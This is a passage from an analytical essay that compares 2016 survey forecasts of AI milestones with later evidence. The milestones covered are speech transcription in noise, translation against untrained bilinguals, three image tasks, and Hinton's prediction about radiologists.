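| African American speech | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

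The two systems transcribed clean readings equally well, but wav2vec 2.0 made about twice as many errors as Whisper on most of the other recordings. Its results on clean readings, the test it had been trained for, did not reveal this brittleness. Whisper's 13.8 percent error rate on Switchboard is also more than double what Microsoft's system had scored six years earlier. The scoring rules differed, but Microsoft had trained its system on some 2,000 hours of telephone calls, and much of its low error rate probably depended on that training.

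Whisper's error rate more than doubled when the microphone was across the meeting room instead of on the speaker's head.

In the first of two comparisons with people, Radford and colleagues tested systems against one person who transcribed speech from several collections. Systems trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as this person on unfamiliar recordings, while Whisper was about as accurate as the person. One person is a very small sample, and an average across collections could hide worse performance by Whisper on the noisiest ones.

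For the other comparison, the researchers sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, meetings, and telephone and internet calls, to five professional transcription services. Four services used only people, and their error rate was a fraction of a percentage point below Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its error rate was 1.15 points below Whisper's. Since the professionals were only slightly more accurate than Whisper, a typical person would probably have been less accurate, at least on these recordings. But the researchers had not chosen the recordings for strong accents or heavy noise.

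In a separate experiment, Radford and colleagues added the chatter of a crowded pub to LibriSpeech readings at different levels and compared Whisper with 14 other systems. Many of the others did better than Whisper when the noise was faint. Whisper beat them all once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 10 decibels, meaning that the speech had less than ten times the power of the noise. The experiment did not test human transcribers, so it cannot settle whether Whisper met the milestone.

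### People and machines in the same noise

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native speakers of British English with wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper at recognizing speech mixed with either a steady hiss or pub noise. In some recordings the speaker wore a cotton face mask. The science news service idw reports that the newest large version of Whisper did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them.

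Patman and Chodroff's study comes closest to testing the phrase "as well as a typical human" in noise, because it compared the machine with listeners rather than transcription firms. However, it varied only the noise and the use of face masks, and did not vary the accents.

Whisper and the human listeners also made different kinds of errors. According to the University of Zurich, where Chodroff works, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write a fragment. Whisper tended to write a complete, grammatical sentence and fill the gaps with "completely wrong information". A reader can see that a fragment is incomplete but may not notice that a fluent sentence is wrong. Two transcripts with the same word error rate may therefore differ in usefulness, and the milestone's "as well as" does not specify whether that difference matters.

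Human and machine errors were harder to tell apart in 2016. Stolcke and Droppo showed conference visitors pairs of faulty transcripts of telephone calls, one by a human and one by a machine. The visitors picked out the human one in only 53 percent of 353 trials, no better than guessing.

*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (2026), a paper about Arabic speech in noise, summarises another experiment, which compared four recognisers with human listeners on English spoken with second-language accents in steady noise. Only Whisper's large model matched or beat the listeners, and only when the noise was fairly low. The paper also cites evidence that echoes alone can raise Whisper's error rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on model size.

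In 2025, researchers tested the largest Whisper model using a measure from hearing clinics, the level of speech relative to noise at which a listener recognises half the words. On unpredictable sentences in American English, the model performed like someone with mild hearing loss. On German speech in echoing rooms, it needed speech at least 5.9 decibels higher relative to the noise than people did, or about four times as powerful. The researchers still estimated that it could beat people with normal hearing on American English in a room without echoes. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* similarly places modern systems between normal hearing and mild impairment.

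Conversations between several people remain harder. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested four recognisers on recordings of nurses visiting patients at home. The most accurate, from Amazon, had an average word error rate of 59 percent, and Whisper's median was 84 percent. Those figures overstate the errors in recognising words, because the researchers also counted a correctly recognised word as wrong if the system assigned it to the wrong speaker. This happened often when people spoke quickly or over each other. Amazon's error rate was 86 percent for remarks of fewer than five words and 37 percent for those longer than eleven.

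It is debatable whether such recordings bear on the milestone. The milestone is worded to include noise but not overlapping speakers, and a typical person asked to transcribe a pub conversation might give up on parts of it too.

### The case for each verdict

Levermore counted the milestone as met in February 2023. He argued that Whisper sometimes beat professional transcribers and was always close to them, so it very likely did as well as a typical person.

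Alexander at first planned to count the milestone as unmet, because he had relied on Beaver's article and thought the question required machines to equal the best human transcribers. Levermore was right about the wording. Beaver was also writing mostly about commercial products, and several of his figures came from studies published before Whisper existed.

A better argument for Alexander's original verdict is that Levermore's inference from professionals to typical people holds only for the kinds of recording that both Whisper and the professionals transcribed. Nobody had selected those recordings for noise or accents. Another reader of Levermore's analysis tried Whisper on a noisy clip with varied accents and judged the transcript worse than a typical person's, though not by much. One clip is weak evidence, but at the start of 2023 not much better was available on the exact conditions in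 the milestone.

The later experiments partly support Levermore. They suggest that a machine can match ordinary listeners in moderate noise, including when the speaker's first language is not English, but that it falls behind in louder noise and echoing rooms. Since the description does not mention a noise level, both judges could cite the same results in support of their verdicts.

One version of Whisper had an average error rate of 9.9 percent on English datasets and 29.2 percent across other languages. If the milestone covers every widely spoken language, as the survey's translation milestone explicitly did, the case that machines have reached it is much weaker.

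The table compares four readings with the survey's two median dates.

| What a machine has to match | Date | Forecast of early 2024 | Forecast of mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals on clear telephone calls | October 2016 | 7 years too late | Almost 10 years too late |
| A typical person on varied recordings | Late 2022 | A little over 1 year too late | About 3.5 years too late |
| Ordinary listeners in hiss and pub noise | By late 2024 | Less than 1 year too early | About 1.5 years too late |
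| Listeners with any accent, in loud noise and echoing rooms | Not shown by October 2026 | At least 2.5 years too early | At least a few months too early |

The researchers look badly wrong only on the first reading, which ignores two of the three conditions in the question they answered. The third reading fits the wording best, at least for English, and puts the combined forecast within a year of the right date. "Feasible" allows a laboratory a year to build the system, so a task that a machine demonstrably performed in late 2024 was feasible by late 2023. On this reading, the forecast of early 2024 would be a few months too late instead of too early. The same allowance raises the errors on the second reading to a little over two years and about four and a half years.

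The fourth reading is the least certain because its experiments used Whisper, and newer recognisers built around large language models may already do better in loud noise. The one-year allowance applies here too, so if a laboratory publishes a system that passes such a test by mid-2027, the task will count as having been feasible by mid-2026, as the median respondent expected.

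## Translating as well as an untrained bilingual

It is harder to tell when a machine has caught up with people at translation than at transcription, because a sentence can have many good translations, while a transcript can be checked word by word. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues set a fairly modest standard. A machine had to translate about as well as someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The combined answers of 42 respondents gave this an even chance of happening within eight years, by mid-2024.

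The survey paper's abstract makes the forecast sound bolder. It lists "translating languages (by 2024)" among the activities in which AI will outperform humans, which changes "about as good" to "better" and omits "unskilled". Someone reading only the abstract would check the forecast against professional translators. Most published evidence also compares machines with professionals, so it fits the abstract better than the question respondents answered.

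### A claim of parity in 2018

Neural networks replaced older methods of machine translation within about two years of the survey. In 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Läubli et al. and Toral et al. challenged the claim and found that the result changed when they used different raters, texts and amounts of context.

Microsoft's raters had judged one sentence at a time, but raters who saw whole documents preferred the human translations. Some mistakes are visible only in context. Suppose an article introduces a woman who runs a bank, and a later sentence leaves out its subject, as Chinese sentences often do. A machine that translates the later sentence alone has to guess the pronoun. If it writes "He resigned in May", only a rater who has read the rest of the article can tell that the pronoun is wrong. A machine may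 also call the same body a "committee" in one sentence and a "commission" in the next. Either word is acceptable, but using both suggests two different bodies.

The choice of texts had also helped the machine. Some of the Chinese articles were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original language, so it is easier to translate back. The human translators did better than the machine on articles first written in Chinese. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than other raters did.

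Later work supports the concern about raters. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) looked at German-to-English translations from 2022 and reports that paid online workers tended to mark down human translations that differed from the reference translation, while favouring literal machine output. Good translators often word the same text differently, so such raters can penalise good human translations.

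None of this settles whether the 2016 milestone was met. The critics showed that Microsoft's system had not matched professional translators, but it might still have matched an untrained bilingual. But even a sound result for Chinese news would have covered only one type of text and one language pair.

### The human entry in a yearly contest

Better evidence comes from WMT, a translation contest that has run every year since 2006. Research teams and companies use their systems to translate texts the systems have not seen. The organisers also commission human translations, and for some language pairs raters score these alongside the machines' output. In one rating method, professional translators mark each error and how serious it is, and a formula turns the errors into a score.

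In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected three years of results from this method. Each row of the table gives the human translation's rank among all rated entries and the share of its passages in which raters marked at least one error. English to German has two ranks in 2022 and 2024 because raters scored two human translations.

| Year | Languages | Place of the human translation | Passages with an error |
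|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
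| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

The human translation came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. In English to German, the only pair that appears in all three years, the better human translation fell from first place to sixth. The raters, instructions and texts changed from year to year, so Kim and colleagues compare rankings within a contest rather than scores.

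A human translation can rank low because the machines were good or because it was bad. The Spanish translation had errors in fewer than a fifth of its passages and still came eighth, which suggests that the machines were very good. The 2023 Chinese-to-English translation is harder to interpret. Raters found errors in almost nine-tenths of its passages, so it may have been poor. But they found errors in nearly as large a share of the 2022 English-to-Chinese translation, which beat every machine, so the share also depends on how strict the raters are.

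The organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), subtitled their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here but ...".

### The contest of 2025

The 2025 contest addressed most of the objections to Microsoft's claim. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that every text was originally written in the language the systems had to translate from. Raters worked through several passages of a document together, and most of them were professional translators, linguists or experienced bilingual raters. The systems had also changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 95 percent of its material as whole documents, which gave it the earlier context needed to tell who had resigned.

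The organisers also made the contest harder. For news, social media posts and speech, they used a model to estimate from the original text how hard each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest ones. The English news consisted of opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. Professional agencies produced the human translations.

For most language pairs, raters marked the errors in a passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. The organisers grouped the entries, using statistical tests to check which differences were larger than chance would explain. Human translations were in the winning group for only six of 15 pairs. The table gives the human translation's group for 13 of those 15 pairs.

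| Group | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| First | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
| Second | English to Chinese and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest machine and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The best machines beat the agency's translation into Czech and Chinese, two of the three difficult languages in the 2016 question, but not into Arabic, the third.

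Some of these placings rest on little evidence. One person rated all the translations into Czech. Two people rated those into Ukrainian, and they spent about 0.3 seconds per word of the original, barely enough to read it once, let alone compare it carefully with a translation. The 39 raters for Chinese often disagreed, with an average correlation of only 0.23 between their scores for the same passages. The three raters for Arabic agreed almost perfectly (0.96).

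The human translation ranked alone in the top group for Icelandic and Japanese, and in Icelandic it scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Icelandic has few speakers, so a machine could fail there and still meet a milestone about popular languages. Japanese is a more serious exception, though a machine that falls short of a professional agency in Japanese could still match an untrained bilingual.

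### What the machines still got wrong

Speech was the hardest material in 2025. For translation into Chinese, the best system averaged 98.3 on fiction and 83.7 on speech, and for Russian the scores were 94.8 and 77.0. The spoken texts came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds. Systems could use the recordings, but the organisers also supplied transcripts made by Whisper, and errors in the transcripts probably account for much of the difficulty. The 2016 question is about written text, so the speech scores matter more for translating conversation than for the milestone.

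The high scores for fiction warrant some caution. The English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the organisers did not select it for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that raters who look for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice. An untrained bilingual might also fail to preserve that voice.

In separate tests of particular weaknesses, the best systems still struggled with non-standard writing, complicated sentences, specialist terms and grammatical gender. Someone who grew up with two languages might do better on some of these. They should find slang and gender fairly easy, but would probably have as much trouble as a machine with the technical terms in a patent.

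For most passages, at least one system produced a translation that scored above 90, but even the best system for a language often scored below that. A person who picked the best machine translation of each passage would therefore get better results than someone who relied on any one system.

Automatic scores cannot replace human raters yet. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably below the best systems. Early results from 2026 have the same problem. In an automatic ranking of that year's entries, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an average place of 1.3 for machine translations that people had corrected. Translations that people had written from scratch had an average place of 13.3 across seven language pairs and never placed above eighth.

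That would be a striking result if human raters confirmed it, because it would put unaided translators well behind many machines. But a person who corrects a machine's draft keeps much of its wording, and an automatic measure may give that wording a higher score even if it is no better. The paper leaves the question to the official evaluation. WMT (2026) planned to include all the submitted systems in that evaluation and to have people compare translations directly.

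The contest is also becoming less useful for comparing people with machines. According to WMT's (2026) rules for a related task, the reference translations for 2026 are machine output that either people have corrected or software has selected and reviewed.

### The verdict of 2023

When Levermore scored the survey in February 2023, he judged that machines had not reached the milestone. He had asked two bilingual friends with no skill in translation, and a third who had taken a university module in it. All three thought they translated web pages better than AI did. He also knew of an organisation that still paid untrained bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese, though he granted that it might just have been slow to change.

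After a few quick tests of ChatGPT, Alexander at first planned to count the milestone as met. He then accepted Levermore's verdict, but said that translation was the milestone he remained most uncertain about. His published list shows it as unmet.

Neither man had much evidence. Levermore's friends were judging their own work, and people may overrate translations that say exactly what they would have said. Another bilingual in the discussion thought that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than he did, although it struggled with idioms. The 2022 contest was the best formal evidence available, and human translations had come first in all three language pairs in the table. But professionals had produced those translations, so the result was consistent with either verdict.

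### What a fair test would need

A direct test would compare machines with people who are fluent in two languages but have never trained or worked as translators. Both would translate the same documents, and raters would score the translations without knowing which came from machines. The raters would have to read both languages well and see whole documents. The testers would also have to make sure that the bilinguals did not use machine translation.

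As worded, the milestone requires a broad test. "Most types of text" should include messages, manuals and contracts as well as news and fiction. "Most popular languages" should include Hindi and Bengali, which the 2025 contest scored only automatically, and Spanish, French and Portuguese, which it left out. The test should also cover translation in both directions, since most of the language pairs that people rated in 2025 started from English. Its organisers would have to decide how large a gap between the machine and an untrained bilingual still counts as "about as good".

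No one seems to have tested machine translation directly against untrained bilinguals. People usually argue instead that a machine that beats professionals must also beat amateurs. This is reasonable if the professional translation is good, but an agency working to a deadline can deliver poor work. A careful amateur might have done better than the professional Chinese-to-English translation that ranked twelfth in 2023.

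If we accept the inference, machines had probably reached the milestone by 2024 or 2025. In 2024 the best systems beat the professional translations in all three language pairs Kim and colleagues list, and in 2025 they did so in most of the pairs that people rated. The survey allows a year for building a system, which makes the date a year earlier, 2023 or 2024. The combined forecast of mid-2024 would then be right to within about a year and a half, and the 2022 survey's forecast of 2027 would be three or four years too late.

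The true date could be earlier, because nobody measured how far untrained bilinguals were behind professionals. If the gap was large, machines may have overtaken untrained bilinguals years before they overtook the agencies, and the 2016 forecast would be too late by the same number of years. A strict judge could instead say that machines have still not reached the milestone, because they struggle with slang, gender and some widely spoken languages. The forecast would then be at least a year too early, even with the allowance for building a system. The forecast seems more likely to have been too late than too early, since the strict judge has to assume that an untrained bilingual would beat systems that already beat many professionals.

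### Languages the machine has never seen

One of the survey's two harder translation milestones requires a machine to match a team of experts at translating a difficult, newly discovered language, with only one bilingual document to learn from. Every word in the new text also appears in that document, which makes the task slightly easier. The combined answers of 35 respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone within 16.6 years, or by around the start of 2033.

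The other task is to translate speech in a language learned only from subtitled films. The number of films is unlimited, and the machine may train on other languages in the usual ways. Thirty-eight respondents gave this an even chance of being achieved within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

Levermore and Alexander judged both milestones unmet in 2023. The date for subtitled films has now passed, but a system published by mid-2027 would still show that the task was feasible on time. Both tests are difficult to set up with current language models, which are trained on so much text that it is hard to prove a language is new to them. Giving a model a grammar book for a rare language would not meet either description, because the book explains rules that the model is supposed to work out from a bilingual document or from films.

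The 2025 contest offers some indirect evidence from two languages with relatively little training text. The best entry for translation into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, averaged 94.5 out of 100, while the best entry for Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 11.5. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, so a system can reuse much of what it has learned from Hindi, but it has no such help with Maasai. The Maasai raters agreed with each other very little (0.17), so the exact Maasai score is unreliable. Still, the gap suggests that systems depend heavily on having seen either the language or a close relative, and they might have seen neither when the language is newly discovered.

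### When speech researchers expected a machine interpreter

The ASRU surveys set a higher standard than the 2016 survey because a machine had to match a human interpreter. Moore and Marxer report that between 2015 and 2021, the median date moved from 2050 to 2036 and the share of respondents who answered "never" fell from 15 percent to zero.

The 2050 forecast is compatible with the machine learning researchers' forecast of 2024, made a few months later, because it set a harder task. An interpreter is a trained professional, and a machine has to recognise speech before it can translate it. The low scores for speech in 2025 suggest that this step makes the task much harder. But the 2050 forecast was probably too pessimistic, even by the speech researchers' own later standard.

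Respondents also estimated when most multilingual people would talk to each other through speech translation on their mobile devices. The median answer was 2060 in 2009, 2044 in 2015 and 2037 in 2021, while the share answering "never" fell from 40 percent to 15 and then 5 percent. In 2015 they expected common use six years before machines could match an interpreter, perhaps because a free, imperfect translation is often good enough. In 2021 they expected it a year after, but that survey had 21 respondents, so the reversal may be chance. The question is also oddly worded, because people who speak several languages are the least likely to need a machine to talk to each other.

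## Three image milestones from the 2016 survey

The ImageNet contest tested whether a machine could name kinds of object after training on roughly 1,200 labelled photographs of each. In the 2016 survey's three image milestones, the machine has much less to work with. It must sort pictures of objects it has no labels for, recognise an object after seeing one picture of it, and show a place from an angle the camera never captured.

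This table turns the answers to both versions of the question, one asking for years and the other for probabilities, into calendar dates.

| Task | 10, 50 and 90% chance by | Chance by 2026, 2036 and 2066 | Combined even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group unfamiliar images | 2018, late 2020, late 2022 | 50, 75 and 99% | 2023 |
| Recognise an object from one image | Late 2020, 2024, 2036 | 25, 60 and 90% | Late 2025 |
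| Make a video from a new angle | 2021, 2026, 2036 | 50, 70 and 99% | About the start of 2028 |

### Sorting objects without names

For the grouping milestone, a machine trains on labelled photographs of some classes and then receives photographs from completely different classes. It has to sort the new photographs by class, for example by putting all the otters in one group and all the violins in another, but it does not have to name the groups. According to the full wording that AI Impacts published, the new classes should be similar to ImageNet's.

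One way to do this starts with a neural network trained to tell the labelled classes apart. The network converts every photograph into a list of numbers, and photographs of similar things tend to get similar lists, even when those things weren't among the labelled classes. A second program sorts the lists into groups. It picks a starting point for each group, assigns every list to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

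Because the piles have no names, an examiner has to match them with the true classes before counting errors. Suppose there are 100 photographs each of otters, beavers and violins. The program makes one pile of 90 otters and 30 beavers, another of 70 beavers and 10 otters, and a third of all the violins. The best match gives 90, 70 and 100 correct photographs, or 87 percent. If the program had put all the otters and beavers in one pile, it would have scored only 67 percent, even though it is sensible to group them as furry river animals.

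The wording requires the machine to group the images "correctly", but it does not specify a minimum accuracy, a human score to match, the number of classes, or whether the machine may know that number in advance. Someone who accepts 87 percent accuracy on three classes could date the milestone years earlier than someone who wants 95 percent on a hundred.

Levermore judged that machines had reached this milestone by February 2023, and Alexander dated it to 2021. Alexander does not name the system or score behind his date in his essay. Levermore's table only marks the milestone as true, and his reasons are in a separate appendix. The two had discussed their lists with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

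No published score accompanies the 2021 date, but if it is right, the forecast of late 2020 was almost exactly on time, especially with the survey's one-year allowance for building a system. The combined forecast of 2023 was two or three years too late. The late 2020 forecast came from only one version of the question. As Alexander points out, the two versions disagreed here too, and the respondents who gave probabilities put the 50% chance about six years later, in 2026.

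### One photograph of a platypus

The second milestone requires a machine to see "only one labeled image of a new object" and then recognise that object in real scenes as well as a typical person can. The survey's example is a machine that sees one picture of a platypus and can then spot platypuses in nature photographs. The machine may train on labelled images of other objects. This seems fair, since a person who sees a platypus for the first time has usually seen other animals.

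In 2016 this was far from normal practice. According to the question, neural networks often needed hundreds of examples, though it also cited some early work on learning from one. In one of the cited papers, Gregory Koch used a "Siamese" network, which processes two images in the same way and then estimates whether they show the same thing. He tested it on handwritten characters, which are much easier to compare than animals. A platypus in a nature photograph may be half under water, facing away from the camera, or very small in the frame.

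The platypus is now a poor test because many image systems learn from huge collections of captioned pictures from the web, which almost certainly include platypuses. A caption works much like a label, so a system that recognises the animal after one example may be using hundreds of others from its training. Removing the word "platypus" from the captions would not entirely solve the problem, because the system could still learn what the animal looks like from the pictures and then need the example only to attach a name.

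A fair test needs objects that are new to the machine, such as tools or toys made for the test and never shown online. The testers would show the machine and a group of people the same photograph of an object, then have them find that object in hundreds of pictures taken indoors and outdoors, in poor light and from odd angles. Some pictures should contain similar objects as decoys. The testers would also need to keep their pictures private, or later systems might train on them.

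The share of pictures that contain the object also affects how often a machine's reports are right. Suppose a machine finds the object in 90 percent of the pictures that contain it and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of the others. If half of 1,000 pictures contain the object, the machine makes 450 correct reports and 25 false ones, so 95 percent of its reports are right. If only ten pictures contain it, the machine makes nine correct reports and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 percent are right. Looking for platypuses along a real river is closer to the second case.

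In a common laboratory test of learning from one example, the system gets one labelled picture from each of five unfamiliar classes and has to say which of the five a new picture shows. The answer is always one of the five, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. A high score shows that the system can compare pictures well, but the milestone also requires it to notice when the object is absent.

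Levermore and Alexander both judged the milestone unmet in 2023, more than three years ago. Since then, models that accept several images at once have become widely available, so a user can supply a photograph of a strange object and ask whether it appears in another picture. This makes the milestone much easier to test, but a few correct answers would not establish that it has been met, because they would not show how often the model gives false alarms, how it compares with people, or whether it had already seen the object in training.

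The forecasts still cannot be far too late. If the 2023 verdicts were right, no laboratory had published such a system by February of that year, so even with a year's allowance, the milestone could not have been feasible before early 2022. The mid-2024 forecast would then be at most a little over two years too late. If no system can pass a fair test in October 2026, that forecast was at least a year too early, but the combined forecast of late 2025 would still be just within its allowance, which runs until late 2026. This milestone's date is the least certain of the three.

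### Walking through a house by another route

The third task is to watch a short video of a scene and build a 3D model of it. The model has to be good enough to make a realistic video of the same scene "from a substantially different angle". The survey's example is making a video of a walk through a house from a video that took a very different path through it.

Neural radiance fields, a technique introduced in 2020, come close to this description. A program first works out where the camera was for each frame by matching details that appear in several frames, such as the corner of a table. A neural network then learns to give a colour and a density for any point in the space the camera moved through and any viewing direction. The density indicates how much light the point blocks, so it is close to zero in empty air and high at the surface of a wall.

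To produce one pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it, weighting each point by how much light it blocks and how much gets past everything in front of it. If the line passes through a thin curtain that blocks 20 percent of the light and then reaches a wall that blocks 90 percent of the rest, the curtain contributes 20 percent of the pixel's colour, the wall contributes 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), and whatever lies behind the wall contributes the remaining 8 percent.

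At first the network's colours and densities are wrong, so its pictures do not match the video. The program compares them with the real frames and adjusts the network to reduce the differences, repeating this many thousands of times. It can then calculate the view from a new camera position. Nobody has to label anything, but in the original method the network learns only one scene and has to be retrained from scratch for the next.

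In 2023 researchers introduced a faster alternative called Gaussian splatting. It represents the scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent coloured blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the pictures they produce match the frames. A computer can draw the blobs quickly enough for a viewer to move around the scene in real time. The method came out after Levermore's February 2023 cutoff, so his verdict cannot depend on it.

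These methods clearly meet part of the wording, since they build a 3D model and can make very realistic pictures from new positions. The "substantially different" requirement is harder to meet. Researchers often test a model on frames held back from the same recording. A held-back frame may have been taken a few centimetres from one used in training, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a different path through the house. Further from the original path, the pictures can contain holes, blurred surfaces and smudges that seem to float.

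A short video makes this worse because it leaves more of the house unseen. Someone who walks down a hall once records the fronts of the cupboards but not their far sides. If the new path comes back the other way, those far sides may fill the picture, and a model that relies only on the recording has no information about them.

Newer systems can fill such gaps with a generative model, which has learned from other pictures what the far side of a cupboard usually looks like. The result may be realistic but not show "the same scene", because the real cupboard could have a broken panel or a coat hanging from it. A strict judge could reject any video with invented details. It seems more reasonable to require accuracy for what the first video showed and only plausibility for the rest, because no person could know about the coat either.

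A direct test would use recordings of two very different paths through each of many houses. A system would build its model from a short video of one path, and judges would compare its version of the other path with the real recording. They could separate errors in areas shown in both videos from guesses about areas shown only in the second.

Levermore counted this milestone as met, but he labels it "Generate video from a photograph" in his table. That is a different task, because a program can make the leaves move in a photograph of a tree without building a 3D model or changing the angle. The label may just be careless shorthand, since he also lists "Read aloud better than humans" for a task that only required a recording indistinguishable from a voice actor's. Grace and colleagues had left both the new-angle and the one-example tasks off their main chart, which they reserved for milestones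 that a short label could describe accurately.

Alexander's date of 2021 fits a generous reading of the wording, although his later tables contradict that date. Neural radiance fields already existed and could produce convincing views of thoroughly filmed scenes. On that reading, the milestone was met about five years before the ten-year median and nearly seven years before the combined date. On the strict reading, neither the technique's existence nor its scores on held-back frames prove that a machine has reached the milestone.

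Even on the strict reading, we cannot yet conclude that the researchers were too hopeful. The ten-year median fell in mid-2026, its one-year allowance runs until mid-2027, and the combined date is more than a year away. "Early" is therefore the best verdict on this milestone, but the error could be anywhere from almost nothing to several years.

### The order in which they came

The 2023 survey does not help determine when machines achieved the three tasks, because Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 list, whether or not they thought it had already been achieved.

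If the 2023 verdicts are right, machines could make a video from a new angle before they could recognise an object from one example. The combined forecasts put one-example recognition about two years earlier than the video, and the respondents who named years also put it first. But the respondents who gave probabilities put these two harder tasks in the same order as the verdicts. They thought the video was twice as likely as one-example recognition by 2026, and also more likely by 2036 and 2066. Their answers were less confident about grouping images, which seems to have come first.

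## Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, was one of the three people whose neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest. At a Toronto conference held by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, he told the audience on 27 October 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", meaning the doctors who specialise in interpreting X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". According to The New Republic, he then added a hedge: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The five years ended in October 2021, and the ten end on 27 October 2026.

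*AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes Hinton saying nearly the same thing to the New Yorker, again with five years and a possible ten, so he had not misspoken. Joshua Gans, an economist who was at the conference, recalls that nobody on the panel objected and that he himself found the argument compelling. Gans now says that the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images was within Hinton's expertise, but that the advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals work and how many scans doctors would order.

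### Matching radiologists on chest X-rays

*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a neural network called CheXNeXt with nine radiologists, three of them still in training. The network and the radiologists looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, on 420 chest X-rays. The majority vote of three chest specialists served as the correct answer.

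The researchers scored the network and the radiologists by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that an X-ray with the finding gets a higher rating than one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. CheXNeXt was better at spotting atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung (0.862 against the radiologists' 0.808). It was worse on enlarged hearts (0.831 against 0.888), emphysema (0.704 against 0.911) and hiatal hernias (0.851 against 0.985). The differences on the other ten findings were not statistically significant. The network took 1.5 minutes to read all the images, while the radiologists took 240 minutes on average.

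Scores could differ noticeably and still count as "no significant difference". On fibrosis, the network scored 0.806 and the radiologists 0.897, but the uncertainty was too large for the gap to be significant. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, which they would normally consult. Still, a network had roughly matched specialists on most of a short list of findings well within Hinton's five years.

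### The same disease at another hospital

All of CheXNeXt's X-rays came from one institution. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well neural networks perform on X-rays from other institutions. They trained networks on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new images from both places and from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

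| Trained on | Tested on | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.750 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.695 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.802 |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.717 |
| Both | Both, pooled | 0.931 |
| Both | Mount Sinai | 0.805 |
| Both | NIH | 0.733 |
| Both | Indiana | 0.815 |

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 overstates the loss of skill, because the higher score was misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and about 1 percent of those from NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91 percent of the pneumonia cases in the pooled collection but only 20 percent of the other X-rays. A program that ranked images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, would have scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time, so a network could easily learn to rank images this way.

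When tested on images from either hospital alone, the network trained on both did no better than it did in Indiana. The networks trained at a single hospital give a better measure of how much accuracy is lost at a new hospital. Their scores fell by 0.055 and 0.085 when each was tested at the other hospital, though neither fell significantly in Indiana, where there were only 39 cases of pneumonia. So the loss was real but smaller than the headline figures suggest. A hospital that buys such a system still has to test it on its own patients, because a high score elsewhere may partly reflect where the test images came from.

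### Replacing the second reader

Good results on stored images have misled people before. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. It did well in trials, and American regulators approved it in 1998. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from community clinics found that clinics using the software had performed 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancers.

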